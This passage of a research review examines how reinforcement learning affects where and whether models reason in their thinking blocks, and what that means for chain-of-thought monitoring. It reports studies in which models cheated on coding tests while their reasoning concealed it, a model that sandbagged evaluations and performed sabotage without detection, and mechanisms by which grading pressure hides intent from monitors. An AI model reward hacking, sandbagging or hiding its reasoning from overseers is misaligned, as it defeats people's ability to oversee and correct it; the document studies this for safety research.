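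There is some evidence that GRPO made the reasoning more productive as well as more common. Zhu and colleagues steered the original Qwen3-8B until it wrote about as many reflection words as the trained model. The steered model scored 0.29, compared with 0.43 for the trained one. Liu and Honavar's steered models also needed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many extra marker words as their trained models for each point of accuracy gained. More productive reasoning would also fit Lai and Nissim's result, in which the trained model surpassed its old thinking-mode accuracy with about two thirds as many tokens.

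The distinction between old and new skills matters less for the question of where the model reasons. In either case, the additional text appeared after the closed thinking block, and readers can see it without examining the model's activations. Length and word counts are the direct evidence for this. The internal measurements help explain why the text grew longer.

### From closed blocks to open ones

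All of this evidence comes from mathematics, mostly competition problems, where long reasoning helps a great deal. Qwen3-8B scored 0.17 on Zhu and colleagues' problems without thinking and 0.74 with it. A capable model would answer a question like 17 × 24 correctly every time, so GRPO would have no signal to lengthen its responses. Leakage may therefore be much weaker on tasks that a model already solves without exploration. The test sets are also small, with 90 and 120 similar problems. Extra attempts at each problem reduce random variation but don't show how the results would carry over to programming, science or conversation.

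The two leakage studies also cover only two model families, Qwen3 and MiniCPM, with at most 8 billion parameters. MiniCPM responded differently from Qwen3 to every method except GRPO. Liu and Honavar attribute this to a mismatch between MiniCPM's own style of reasoning and the texts used for fine-tuning and self-distillation. Larger models, or hybrids whose developers separated the thinking and non-thinking modes more firmly, might leak less.

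The accuracies above suggest that, if the block were open, an outcome reward would initially favour keeping the reasoning inside it. In the notation of the two-option example, Qwen3-8B's advantage for reasoning in the block is about 0.74 − 0.17 = 0.57, and it would still be about 0.31 after training with the block closed. This suggests that reasoning returned to the visible output because the model needed it and could not write it in the block.

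Qwen3-8B is more accurate in thinking mode when it has enough tokens to finish, but a short token limit during training could reverse that advantage. Zhu and colleagues allowed the model only about 8,000 tokens per response during training, while its thinking-mode responses to AIME problems averaged 16,000 to 18,000. With an open block, that limit would cut off many responses to problems of that difficulty before they reached an answer. A model that learned to reason more briefly after a closed block could then score higher.

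## Experiments in which the thinking text remains but loses its effect

Reasoning can also stay in the thinking block but lose its effect on the answer. Suppose a model correctly answers 408 to 17 × 24 after a thinking block that reads "I'll split this into smaller parts, work through them carefully and check the result." That sentence would fit any multiplication, and the model would probably have given the same answer without it, even though the tags are in order and the block has a reasonable number of tokens.

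Counting tags or tokens can't show whether the thinking text still affects the answer. The text may not depend on the question, or the answer may not depend on the text, and either can happen without the other. For example, a block that only repeats "17 × 24" depends entirely on the question but contains no step towards the answer. A reminder to look for mistakes is the same for every question, but it may change the answer by making the model check its work.

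### Agents that wrote less and less

An early sign of the problem came from agents, models that take actions and see the results over several turns. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on small games. In Bandit, the model chooses once between two professions, one of which represents a riskier option with a higher payoff. A reversed version assigns the riskier option to the profession that seems less likely to fit it. In Sokoban, the model pushes boxes onto targets over several turns. The game determined the reward, except for a penalty of 0.1 for responses without the required thinking and answer tags.

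| Average tokens | Bandit | Reversed Bandit | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| With thinking, at the start | 66.0 | 68.8 | 307.1 |
| With thinking, after 200 steps | 17.6 | 30.7 | 89.5 |
| Without thinking, at the start | 12.7 | 12.7 | 68.6 |
| Without thinking, after 200 steps | 12.4 | 13.0 | 60.0 |

The paper labels these figures as the length of the thinking block, but it also gives figures for models without a block, so the figures probably count the whole response. If so, thinking added 53 tokens to a Bandit response at the start and 5 at the end. In Sokoban, the difference fell from 239 tokens to 30. Five tokens is hardly enough for the tags, so the Bandit model had almost stopped reasoning while still avoiding the penalty.

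In Bandit, thinking helped with professions that the model had not seen in training. It succeeded 100% of the time with thinking and 81% without. But training rewarded only choices between a familiar pair, where a model can memorise the better option. In Sokoban, success rates with and without thinking were almost equal, at 21.5% and 20.7%.

Some of the remaining reasoning was also wrong. Wang and colleagues give examples in which the model describes a situation that doesn't match the game and still earns a high reward. They suggest that a reward for the result can't distinguish sound reasoning from successful trial and error.

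### Reasoning that would fit any question

Reasoning can also stay fluent and varied but no longer depend on the model's situation. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) call this template collapse. They studied it mainly in Qwen2.5-3B, which they trained on seven tasks, including Sokoban, mathematics, web shopping and programming.

The definition uses two quantities from information theory. Let X be everything the model has seen before it starts to think, and Z the text it then writes. The conditional entropy H(Z | X) measures how uncertain the text remains for someone who knows X. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much knowing X reduces the uncertainty about the text:

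I(X; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | X)

For example, two models might each be asked 17 × 24 or 15 × 12 with equal probability, and each pick at random between two texts for each question.

| | Texts for 17 × 24 | Texts for 15 × 12 | Total entropy | Conditional entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific reasoning | "17 × 20 + 17 × 4" or "17 × 25 − 17" | "15 × 10 + 15 × 2" or "30 × 6" | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
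| Template | "I'll split the numbers" or "I'll go step by step" | The same two | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Developers often track entropy during training to check that a model's reasoning stays varied. Here the conditional entropy is 1 bit for both models, so developers would need the mutual information to detect the template.

Real reasoning is too long and varied for an exact calculation, so Wang and colleagues use an estimate. They take the reasoning texts from a training batch and compute the model's probability for each text after every question in the batch. One measure is the share of texts that are most probable after their original question. If the reasoning were a pure template, this share would be no higher than from guessing, or about 1.6% with 64 questions.

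Without a countermeasure, the share fell early in training, before the success rate did, while conditional entropy stayed high. Across runs with different settings, one mutual-information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures. The +0.39 correlation is moderate and accounts for about 15% of the variation in the runs' ranking. It may also partly reflect the choice of runs, because some used a filter, described below, that raised both mutual information and success.

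Format checks did not detect the collapse either. *RAGEN-v2*, an earlier version of the paper by Wang, Gui and colleagues, reports runs in which nearly all responses had a valid format while mutual information was low. Reasoning length is also unreliable. The researchers treat shrinking reasoning as a sign of template collapse, but it shrank in all eight training runs they plot, including a Sokoban run with the filter that is supposed to prevent the collapse.

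Mutual information has its own weakness, because a block that merely copies the question would score well. In later turns, X also includes the model's earlier reasoning, so a block could score well by repeating that reasoning.

### Filtering questions by reward variance

The proposed cause of template collapse is a weak reward signal, which occurs, for example, when every response to a question earns the same reward. Many training setups also include a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which rewards less predictable text. These terms still act on every question in the same way when the reward signal is weak, and Wang and colleagues argue that they gradually erase the differences between the reasoning for different questions.

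To test this, *RAGEN-v2* sorted questions into six groups by the variance of their rewards and measured how strongly the task reward and the KL and entropy terms pushed the weights in each group. The push from the task reward grew with the variance, while the push from the KL and entropy terms stayed flat, as predicted. The sizes fit the explanation less well. In the plots for GRPO, the task reward's axis runs up to 9, while the axis for the KL and entropy terms stops at 0.1. The main text says the task reward's push nearly vanishes in the lowest groups, but the caption calls it substantial and mostly uninformative. If the caption is right, noise from the task reward could matter more than the KL and entropy terms.

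The remedy is to update the model only on questions with high reward variance. A filter ranks the questions by variance and keeps the top ones until they account for a set share of the total, such as 90%. If four questions have variances of 0.25, 0.20, 0.04 and 0.01, it keeps the first two. The table shows the highest success rate during training, in percent, without and with the filter. PPO is an older algorithm that usually estimates expected rewards with a second network, and Dr. GRPO is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation.

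| Algorithm | Sokoban | FrozenLake (navigation) | MetaMathQA (mathematics) | Countdown (number puzzles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.9 → 28.9 | 67.0 → 77.9 | 92.6 → 93.2 | 97.9 → 97.9 |
| DAPO | 16.2 → 21.3 | 66.8 → 68.9 | 90.8 → 93.6 | 95.7 → 97.3 |
| GRPO | 12.1 → 21.1 | 70.9 → 67.9 or 73.2 | 91.2 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.9 |
| Dr. GRPO | 12.1 → 11.7 | 23.2 → 23.8 | 91.2 → 92.6 | 96.5 → 97.9 |

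The later version of the paper reports a 3.0-point loss for GRPO on FrozenLake, while the earlier version reports a 2.3-point gain. Both report an average gain of 3.7 points over the four tasks, which fits only the earlier figure. Most of the large improvements are in Sokoban, where the unfiltered models rarely succeeded.

In a more direct test, the researchers ranked the questions by reward variance, split them into quarters and trained a separate model on each. Both success and mutual information fell steadily from the highest-variance quarter to the lowest. Reward variance therefore affects how closely the reasoning follows the question, though the test doesn't show that the KL and entropy terms are responsible.

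### Reasoning that the answer does not need

Template collapse concerns the link from question to text. Yu and colleagues, in the 40-task experiment mentioned earlier, measured the link from text to answer. Their causal importance of reasoning (CIR) starts with a response whose reasoning is T tokens long. They cut the reasoning after k tokens, force the model to answer, and record the probability pₖ of the answer it originally gave. They then compare pₖ with p_T, the probability after the full reasoning:

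CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probabilities differ when each is treated as a yes-or-no distribution. With base-2 logarithms, it runs from 0 to 1. If a model would answer 408 with probability 0.9 at every cut, CIR is 0. If the probability stays at 0.1 until the last token and then jumps to 0.9, CIR is about 0.53.

A low CIR doesn't always mean that the reasoning was useless. A model that finds the answer in the first tenth of its text and spends the rest checking it would have a CIR of only about 0.05, even if it could not have answered without that first tenth.

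Their other measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether the reasoning text contains the solution. The researchers delete the final answer from the text and ask GPT-4o-mini to work out the answer from what remains, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. For example, "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, so I add them" would score 1, while "I'll multiply the numbers step by step" would score 0 because the numbers appear only in the question.

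Training Qwen2.5-3B on an outcome reward lowered CIR on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Tasks that started with low values tended to end with low values; the rank correlation between starting and final values was 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR. On matrix puzzles, accuracy rose while the reasoning shrank to a general plan with no intermediate matrices.

On tasks where CIR and SR both ended below 0.15, the reasoning models were on average 5 percentage points less accurate than the models that Yu and colleagues trained to answer directly. On the other tasks, they were 18 points more accurate. The low scores therefore mostly occurred on tasks where the written reasoning didn't help, which makes the checking explanation less likely. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

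### Worked examples and extra rewards

A further experiment showed that written reasoning can help on eight of the low-scoring tasks, mostly logic and algorithmic puzzles. Before reinforcement learning, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini, leaving out the final answers. The approximate values after reinforcement learning were as follows.

| Worked examples | Final CIR | Final SR |
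|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 0.3 without examples and reached roughly 0.5 to 0.63 with the larger sets of examples. So written steps could help on these tasks, but the outcome reward alone did not teach the model to write useful ones. This is probably because the model had not been trained to reason before answering, and so rarely produced useful steps to reinforce.

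The researchers also tried adding CIR or SR to the outcome reward, with a weight of 1, instead of using worked examples. Either addition generally raised both measures, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could exploit an SR reward by copying the question into its thinking block. SR still improved when the researchers removed paraphrases of the question before scoring, so copying doesn't explain the whole gain.

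A CIR reward has a different loophole, because the model can earn more by getting worse at answering when its reasoning stops early, even if the full text is no more informative. SR also rose, which suggests that this was not the only change.

### Better answers after unchanged thinking

Reinforcement learning may also improve what a model writes after the thinking block without making the reasoning inside it more useful. Li, Pang and Yu (2026), in *RLVR Training of LLMs Does Not Improve Thinking Ability for General QA*, call this thinking stagnation. They paired versions of a model from before and after training, with one writing the thinking block and the other writing the answer.

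For mathematics, the reward depended on whether the answer was correct. For open-ended questions, a neural reward model scored the responses, so that reward is not strictly an outcome reward. The table shows gains over the untrained model, measured in reward for the ExpertQA questions and in percentage points of accuracy for MATH.

| Model and questions | New thinking, old answering | Old thinking, new answering | Both new |
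|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, ExpertQA | +0.0007 | +0.0306 | +0.0340 |
| Qwen3-4B, ExpertQA | −0.0003 | +0.0289 | +0.0300 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 1.5B, ExpertQA | +0.0151 | +0.0209 | +0.0337 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | +7.6 | +7.5 | +9.2 |

On ExpertQA, the Qwen3 models' new thinking barely helped the old answering model, but the distilled model's thinking did improve.

Thinking that has stopped improving can still affect a model's answers. On AlpacaEval, another set of open-ended questions, giving Qwen3-1.7B the thinking of Qwen3-8B raised its win rate against a reference model from 46% to 57%. But when a model can earn more reward through wording and presentation, training puts less pressure on it to improve its reasoning.

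Li and colleagues propose START (Separated Thinking And Response Training) as a remedy. In its first phase, the model writes complete responses and the reward depends on the answer, but only the tokens in the thinking block contribute to the update. The second phase trains on all the tokens as usual. On ExpertQA, the final reward was 0.2201 with START and 0.2182 with ordinary GRPO, and a judge preferred START's responses in 59% of comparisons. When the old model answered from the new thinking, the responses based on START's thinking won 68% of comparisons.

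The method separates thinking from answering less than its name suggests, because both use the same weights and an update from the thinking tokens also changes how the model answers. After the first phase, combining the updated model's answering with the old model's thinking raised the reward by 0.0055, more than the 0.0046 gained by combining updated thinking with old answering. By the end of the second phase, the separate contribution of the thinking had fallen to 0.0034, about a tenth of the total gain, compared with 2% under ordinary GRPO.

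### When reasoning becomes easier to monitor

Reinforcement learning can also make reasoning more informative to a reader. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, rewarding only correctness and format. Both models already had extensive training in reasoning. In most of the tests, the researchers added a hint to a question and had another model, the monitor, judge from the reasoning whether the hint had influenced the answer. Their monitorability score is the share of influenced cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of uninfluenced cases that it clears.

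| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four types | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Instruction-following tasks, which require a response to satisfy explicit constraints, gave the largest early gain, and the full mixture gave the largest total gain. The early gains are somewhat overstated because they use the best checkpoint from the first 300 steps, and random variation alone would usually make at least one checkpoint score better than the starting model. Some results were negative. For example, training Qwen3-4B on science made its reasoning less monitorable on code and in tests where a model conceals its abilities.

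Higher monitoring scores did not come with greater capability. Checkpoints with higher scores tended to attend less to the thinking block and more to the prompt while writing the answer. Because the hints are in the prompt, a model could mention a hint in its reasoning and still take it directly from the prompt when it answers. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could make models seem more monitorable than they are.

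They therefore also changed the conclusions of reasoning texts and checked whether the answers changed too. For Qwen3-4B, the reasoning's measured influence on the answer rose and fell with monitorability on most tasks. The relationship was less consistent for the smaller model.

Xiong's results are compatible with the losses that Yu and colleagues found, because Xiong's team started with models that had already been trained in separate reasoning and Yu's team started with models that had not. A few worked examples reversed the losses in Yu's models.

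Question difficulty also affected monitorability. For the smaller model, average monitorability reached 0.39 after training on easy mathematics problems and 0.21 after training on hard ones. Reward variance alone may not explain this gap, since a problem that a model solves 4 times in 16 has the same variance as one it solves 12 times in 16. Raising the limit on response length during training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered monitorability from 0.36 to 0.29.

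### A KL penalty on the reasoning

In their June 2026 post *Preliminary investigation*, Satvik Golechha, Sid Black and Joseph Bloom of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) examined a case in which the reasoning stayed readable but concealed what the model did. They trained models on programming problems so hard that the models solved fewer than 2% of them. The prompt described three ways to cheat the tests and told the model not to use them, but the models learned to cheat anyway.

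The comparison consists of four pairs of runs with and without a KL penalty, three with different random seeds of Olmo-3-32b and one with Qwen-2.5-32b. Another model judged whether the reasoning matched the code, for example whether it mentioned the cheat that the code then used. For Olmo, mismatches were consistently more common with the penalty, and without it the model mostly described its cheating. For Qwen, the mismatch rate was about 70% without the penalty and nearly 100% with it.

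UK AISI's explanation is that the model could cheat without writing out its reasoning, so the outcome reward did not preserve the text describing the cheating. The KL penalty favours text that the original model would have written, here an honest attempt at the problem. In the terms introduced earlier, the penalty acts as a reasoning reward that conflicts with the output reward. The penalty was fairly strong (β = 0.02, twenty times DeepSeek's value for R1), though the rewards were also larger.

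When the researchers applied the penalty only to the code, the mismatch rate fell to about 50%. This supports their explanation, but half of the effect remained, perhaps because changes to how the model writes code also affect how it reasons. Adding a penalty of 0.5 for a mismatch almost eliminated mismatches, even though the reward for successful cheating was 4. This penalty relied on the same judge that measured the result, so the model may partly have learned what the judge accepts.

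### Signs of reasoning outside the block

Most of these results concern reasoning that lost its effect, stayed the same or misdescribed what the model did. *RAGEN* mainly shows models leaving reasoning out of a block that still has the right tags. None of the studies systematically measured how much reasoning appeared in the visible output, so they provide little evidence that reasoning moved there and can't rule it out.

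A low CIR could result from relocation, because if a model did its working after the thinking block, cutting the block short would hardly change the answer. Relocation is unlikely to explain most of Yu and colleagues' findings, since rule-based programs graded the answers and extra working could have lowered the model's score. But the paper's comparison with direct answering doesn't rule it out, because the models that answered directly could also have written some working in their answers.

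In the MATH experiment by Li and colleagues, the new answering model improved almost as much with the old thinking as with the new, although they attribute most of the gain to better thinking. The answering model may similarly have learned to correct mistakes or finish incomplete calculations in the visible output. Comparing the lengths of the old and new answers would help show whether it did.

An appendix to the UK AISI post gives the clearest sign of reasoning in a second place. After training, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote two reasoning texts, one after the other, and described their cheating in one of them. GPT-OSS already had an analysis channel when the researchers began rewarding it for using thinking tags, so one text may have been in the channel and the other in the tags. The post doesn't specify where each text appeared or how often this happened. The researchers checked both texts,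 but a monitor that read only one could have missed the cheating.

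## What released models show and why the location of reasoning matters for oversight

Released models also put reasoning outside the thinking block. In *Beyond Correctness*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in hybrid models that accept images as well as text. Their benchmark, PatternEval, has 2,415 image-question pairs: 1,181 on recognising and locating things in images, 579 on reading text and charts, and 655 that need outside knowledge or several steps of inference. They ran 25 model configurations from the Qwen, Kimi, Seed, Claude, MiMo and GPT families, each with thinking on and off. A judge model, Seed-2.0-Pro, then read the visible output and ignored any separate reasoning.

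Chain-of-thought leakage, in their definition, means that traces of the working process, such as draft analysis, self-correction or thinking markers, appear in the answer the user sees. A concise, polished explanation doesn't count, even if the thinking block is empty. For 17 × 24, "17 × 25 is 425, wait, that's one 17 too many, so 408" would be leakage, but "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, which makes 408" wouldn't. The leakage rate therefore misses tidy reasoning that has moved out of the block.

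The leakage rate averaged about 22% with thinking off and about 3% with thinking on. The overall average was 12.75% across 50 results, one for each configuration in each mode. The table shows some of these results, in percent.

| Model | Leakage, thinking off | Leakage, thinking on | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47.4 | 0.1 | 66.5 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 32.2 | 13.5 | 25.2 | 23.1 |
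| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.4 | 1.5 | 59.5 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 25.7 | 3.0 | 62.0 | 68.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.9 | 1.9 | 61.1 | 67.7 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 4.5 | 2.1 | 66.9 | 73.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1 | 0.2 | 30.7 | 44.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 59.2 | 74.9 |

GPT-5.5 hardly leaked, so turning thinking off doesn't have to cause leakage. But it also lost 15.7 points of accuracy without thinking, the most of any model. The five configurations that leaked in fewer than 10% of their non-thinking responses, three from the GPT family and two from Seed, lost 11.5 points on average, compared with 4.9 for the other 20. This gap would make sense if the leaked text was reasoning that improved accuracy. But the five configurations come from only two developers, so the gap could just as well come from stronger thinking modes.

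Leakage also seems to depend on the task. Besides leakage, PatternEval covers needless repetition, contradiction, and "performative" reasoning that doesn't support its conclusion. With thinking off, Kimi-K2.6 showed at least one of these four failures in 88% of its answers to reasoning questions, but only 3% of its answers about what an image contained.

These rates don't estimate how often ordinary users encounter leakage. Wang and colleagues built the test set around prompts that had produced failures, and emphasised difficult non-thinking responses. That choice raises the rates and probably widens the gap between the modes. The judge also assessed its own answers and those of its successor, Seed-2.1-Pro. Both models had low leakage rates, which may be partly because the judge missed leakage in answers written in its own style, but the GPT models had even lower rates.

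### Why a snapshot cannot identify the cause

Before release, a model goes through several stages of training, and any of them could teach it to write its working in the visible output. The fine-tuning examples for non-thinking mode may contain solutions with self-corrections. A small model trained to imitate a larger one may copy its leakage. Reinforcement learning may then strengthen the habit, weaken it or leave it unchanged. PatternEval's main results come from models that had already been through all these stages, so they are consistent with any of these explanations.

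Comparing different models doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the models also differ in data and size. Comparing one model with thinking on and off doesn't isolate it either. With thinking off, the model can only write its reasoning in the visible output, so the two modes would differ somewhat however the developer had trained the model. Software can also make reasoning appear to leak. If a parser fails to recognise the boundary of a thinking block, reasoning that the model put inside the block ends up in the answer.

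To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, researchers need to compare the same model before and after it. Wang and colleagues did this with the small 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL. They trained both models with GRPO on 44,200 prompts, with thinking turned off and a reward only for correct answers. In separate runs, they also penalized the four failures.

| | Before training | Reward for correctness only | Correctness with penalty |
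|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage, 4B | 25.8% | 33.8% | 24.5% |
| Leakage, 8B | 23.4% | 31.5% | 17.2% |
| PatternEval accuracy, 4B | 45.7% | 48.1% | 47.3% |
| PatternEval accuracy, 8B | 49.4% | 50.6% | 50.7% |

Rewarding only correctness raised leakage by about 8 points in both models, which agrees with the closed-block experiments on text-only models. Needless repetition rose by about 11 points, so part of the change may be a general drift towards longer, looser answers. The researchers did not report results for thinking mode after training, so it is unclear whether a model with an open block would also start to leak.

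### Monitors that read only part of a response

None of the non-thinking interfaces in PatternEval returned a separate reasoning channel, so a monitor or log limited to such a channel would have missed all the leaked drafts and self-corrections.

A developer can fix this by having the monitor read everything. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, describes monitoring "full trajectories" in the company's internal development and deployment. A trajectory is the complete record of what a model writes and does during a task, including its reasoning. Moving reasoning out of the thinking block would not by itself hide it from a monitor that reads the whole record and handles text inside and outside the block equally well.

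People outside the developer often can't do this. A user may see the visible output and a short summary of the block, while an outside auditor may receive logs of only one part. If the model has split its reasoning between the block and the output, each reader has an incomplete account that looks complete. In the cheating experiment with GPT-OSS, the model described its cheating in only one of two reasoning texts, so someone who had only the other text would not have seen that description.

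### Pressure on the visible output

Developers grade answers for brevity, tone and organisation, and these grades also apply to any reasoning a model does in its visible output. DeepSeek limited this pressure on R1's reasoning by scoring only the final summary for helpfulness.

Wang and colleagues' penalty is one such grade. A detector model checked a random 60% of responses, and a correct answer lost 0.05 of its reward if the detector found leakage. When every answer in a group is correct, standard GRPO scales this small penalty up to full strength, as it does with a format reward.

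Compared with training on correctness alone, adding the penalty lowered average accuracy on ten other benchmarks from 77.9% to 76.0% for the 4B model and from 79.6% to 78.9% for the 8B model. Wang and colleagues suggest that exploratory, self-correcting text helps the smaller model reach the answer. Users may well prefer the cleaner responses. But when the thinking block is closed, the response is the only place the model can show its working to a monitor, and the penalty discourages it from doing so.

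In March 2025, OpenAI warned that strongly supervising models' reasoning could teach them to hide their intent while continuing to misbehave. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Its guidelines recommend that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This precaution works only if the reasoning stays in the thinking block, because a grader has to read the visible output, including any reasoning that appears there.

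*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025) reports that training on the output alone can make reasoning in the thinking block less informative, even though the grader never sees that reasoning. It describes two ways this can happen. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may generalise and write safe-looking reasoning too. Safe-looking reasoning may also make a safe-looking answer more likely, in which case the reward for the answer reinforces the reasoning that preceded it.

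A made-up case shows how the second process works under GRPO. Suppose a model sometimes cheats on programming tests, and a grader that sees only the visible answer subtracts 1 point if the answer mentions the cheat. The answer mentions it 60% of the time when the thinking block does, and 10% of the time when the block doesn't. Responses whose blocks leave out the cheat then score 0.5 points higher on average, and because GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, such blocks become more common.

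A developer could prevent this by applying the penalty only to the visible output tokens. The penalty's effect could still generalise to the thinking block because the same weights produce both parts, which is also why Li and colleagues changed their model's answers by training only on its thinking tokens. A separate block therefore protects reasoning from the graders' direct pressure but not from these indirect effects.

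Models also seem to control their wording better in the visible output than in their reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a March 2026 study in which researchers gave more than 13 models writing instructions, such as answering a genetics question without the word "chromosome". Most models complied less than 10% of the time in their reasoning, but 38% to 69% of the time in their final output. A model trained or instructed to disguise a plan might therefore do it better in the visible output.

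The study doesn't fully support that inference, because it compared reasoning with ordinary answers. Reasoning that has moved into an answer might be as hard to control as reasoning in a thinking block. The difference in control between reasoning and answers may also be shrinking. According to the news site Forkast, control over reasoning text rose from 16.1% in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% in Astra.

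### When visible reasoning helps the user

When a provider hides the thinking block or shows only a summary of it, reasoning that moves into the answer can be easier for users to check, because they can read the answer in full. For example, if a model shows its reasoning when answering a question about a chart, the user may notice which bar it misread. Moving that reasoning back into a hidden block would give the developer's monitor more to read but leave the user with less to check.

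Reasoning in the visible answer may also be easier to follow. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, often mixed nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning but then wrote perfectly coherent final responses. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. Reasoning that moves into the answer could be clearer than reasoning in the thinking block if the model writes it the way it normally writes answers. Zhu and colleagues' results partly fit this, since Qwen3-8B's working after a closed block contained far fewer reflection words per thousand tokens than its normal thinking did.

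Text that is clear because the model wrote it for a reader may not be the working that produced the answer, though. The order of the text provides a simple check, because models generate tokens in sequence. In "408, because 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68", the explanation can't have helped to produce the 408 before it. In "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, so 408", it could have, but only an intervention on the text could show whether it did.

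The argument that reasoning has moved into the visible output is fairly strong when thinking is turned off, because the hidden block is empty and the user can read all the written working. It is much weaker when the model reasons in both places, because the model may have settled the answer in the hidden block and then written the visible steps as a tidied account for the user. The two cases can look identical to someone who sees only the visible output.

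PatternEval contains some evidence of visible reasoning that is mostly for show. Its label for performative reasoning applies to analysis that adds no information and to evidence that doesn't support the conclusion. With thinking off, GPT-5 Nano leaked in only 2% of its responses but gave performative reasoning in 28%. The average rate of performative reasoning over all 50 rows was 4.72%. That may be an underestimate, because the judge did not count performative reasoning separately when it occurred inside leaked text. It is also less certain than the leakage rate, because judges agreed less with human annotators on this label.

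The gain in readability may not last either. Wang and colleagues treat leakage as a defect to train away, and a provider that wants concise answers has good reason to do the same. Providers could instead let users check the reasoning by showing them the thinking block, which would not expose the text to the output graders. But once users read the block, the provider has a reason to make it presentable, which brings back some of the same pressure.

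### OpenAI's statements on monitorability

Even a monitor that reads the full record may not find what it needs. OpenAI states in its safety overview that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, has more control over its reasoning text, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The model card reports significantly lower "full-context monitorability" at most output lengths, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

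These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. OpenAI calls keeping reasoning monitorable a core goal of its research, but also concludes that it needs ways to audit alignment that don't rely on reading the reasoning.

The overview does not mention where Astra writes its reasoning. The change it describes is closer to omission than relocation, since the revealing information is missing from the reasoning text and OpenAI doesn't report finding it in the visible output. OpenAI also found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. That would fit the theory that a model can most easily omit the steps it doesn't need to write down.

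The guidelines on training don't fill this gap, at least as The Indian Express reports them. They cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, and they include a recommendation about which graders see the reasoning but no rule about where the model should write it. A developer who follows the recommendation would still have to check whether reasoning has appeared in the text that graders see.

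Astra's design raises the further possibility that models could stop reasoning in text altogether. The model uses a looped Transformer, which passes its internal activations through the same layers repeatedly. Forkast describes the resulting reasoning traces as much less legible than Sol's. Several safety experts interviewed by Fortune (2026) were more worried about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until a model's reasoning was completely opaque. One of them, the forecaster and former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead the development of an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

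Since then, OpenAI has proposed making the development of more capable models depend on monitoring. In November 2026, Pachocki called for shared capability limits that would hold until monitoring reached a concrete milestone, such as "a successor to CoT monitors", according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*. CoT, or chain of thought, is the written reasoning. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, then proposed that the first shared threshold focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

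Such a threshold would need a measure of monitorability, and some measures would miss relocation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour "from a model's reasoning and actions". If a model moved its reasoning from the block to the visible output and the monitor still caught every problem, a score based on the whole record of reasoning and actions would not change. The score would accurately measure what the monitor can catch today, but it would not show that the reasoning was now under pressure from the output graders. Developers could detect the move by also scoring a monitor that reads only the block and tracking the difference between the two scores during training.

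## How format rewards affect where reasoning is written

Developers who want a model to keep its reasoning in the thinking block usually add a format reward, as DeepSeek did for R1. This reward can outweigh the small differences in accuracy that might otherwise move the reasoning into the visible output. Its effect depends on how the developer combines it with the outcome reward and which formats the checking program accepts.

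### Four designs

Let a be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and let f be 1 if the response passes the format check and 0 otherwise. The simplest design adds a format bonus with a weight λ:

R = a + λf

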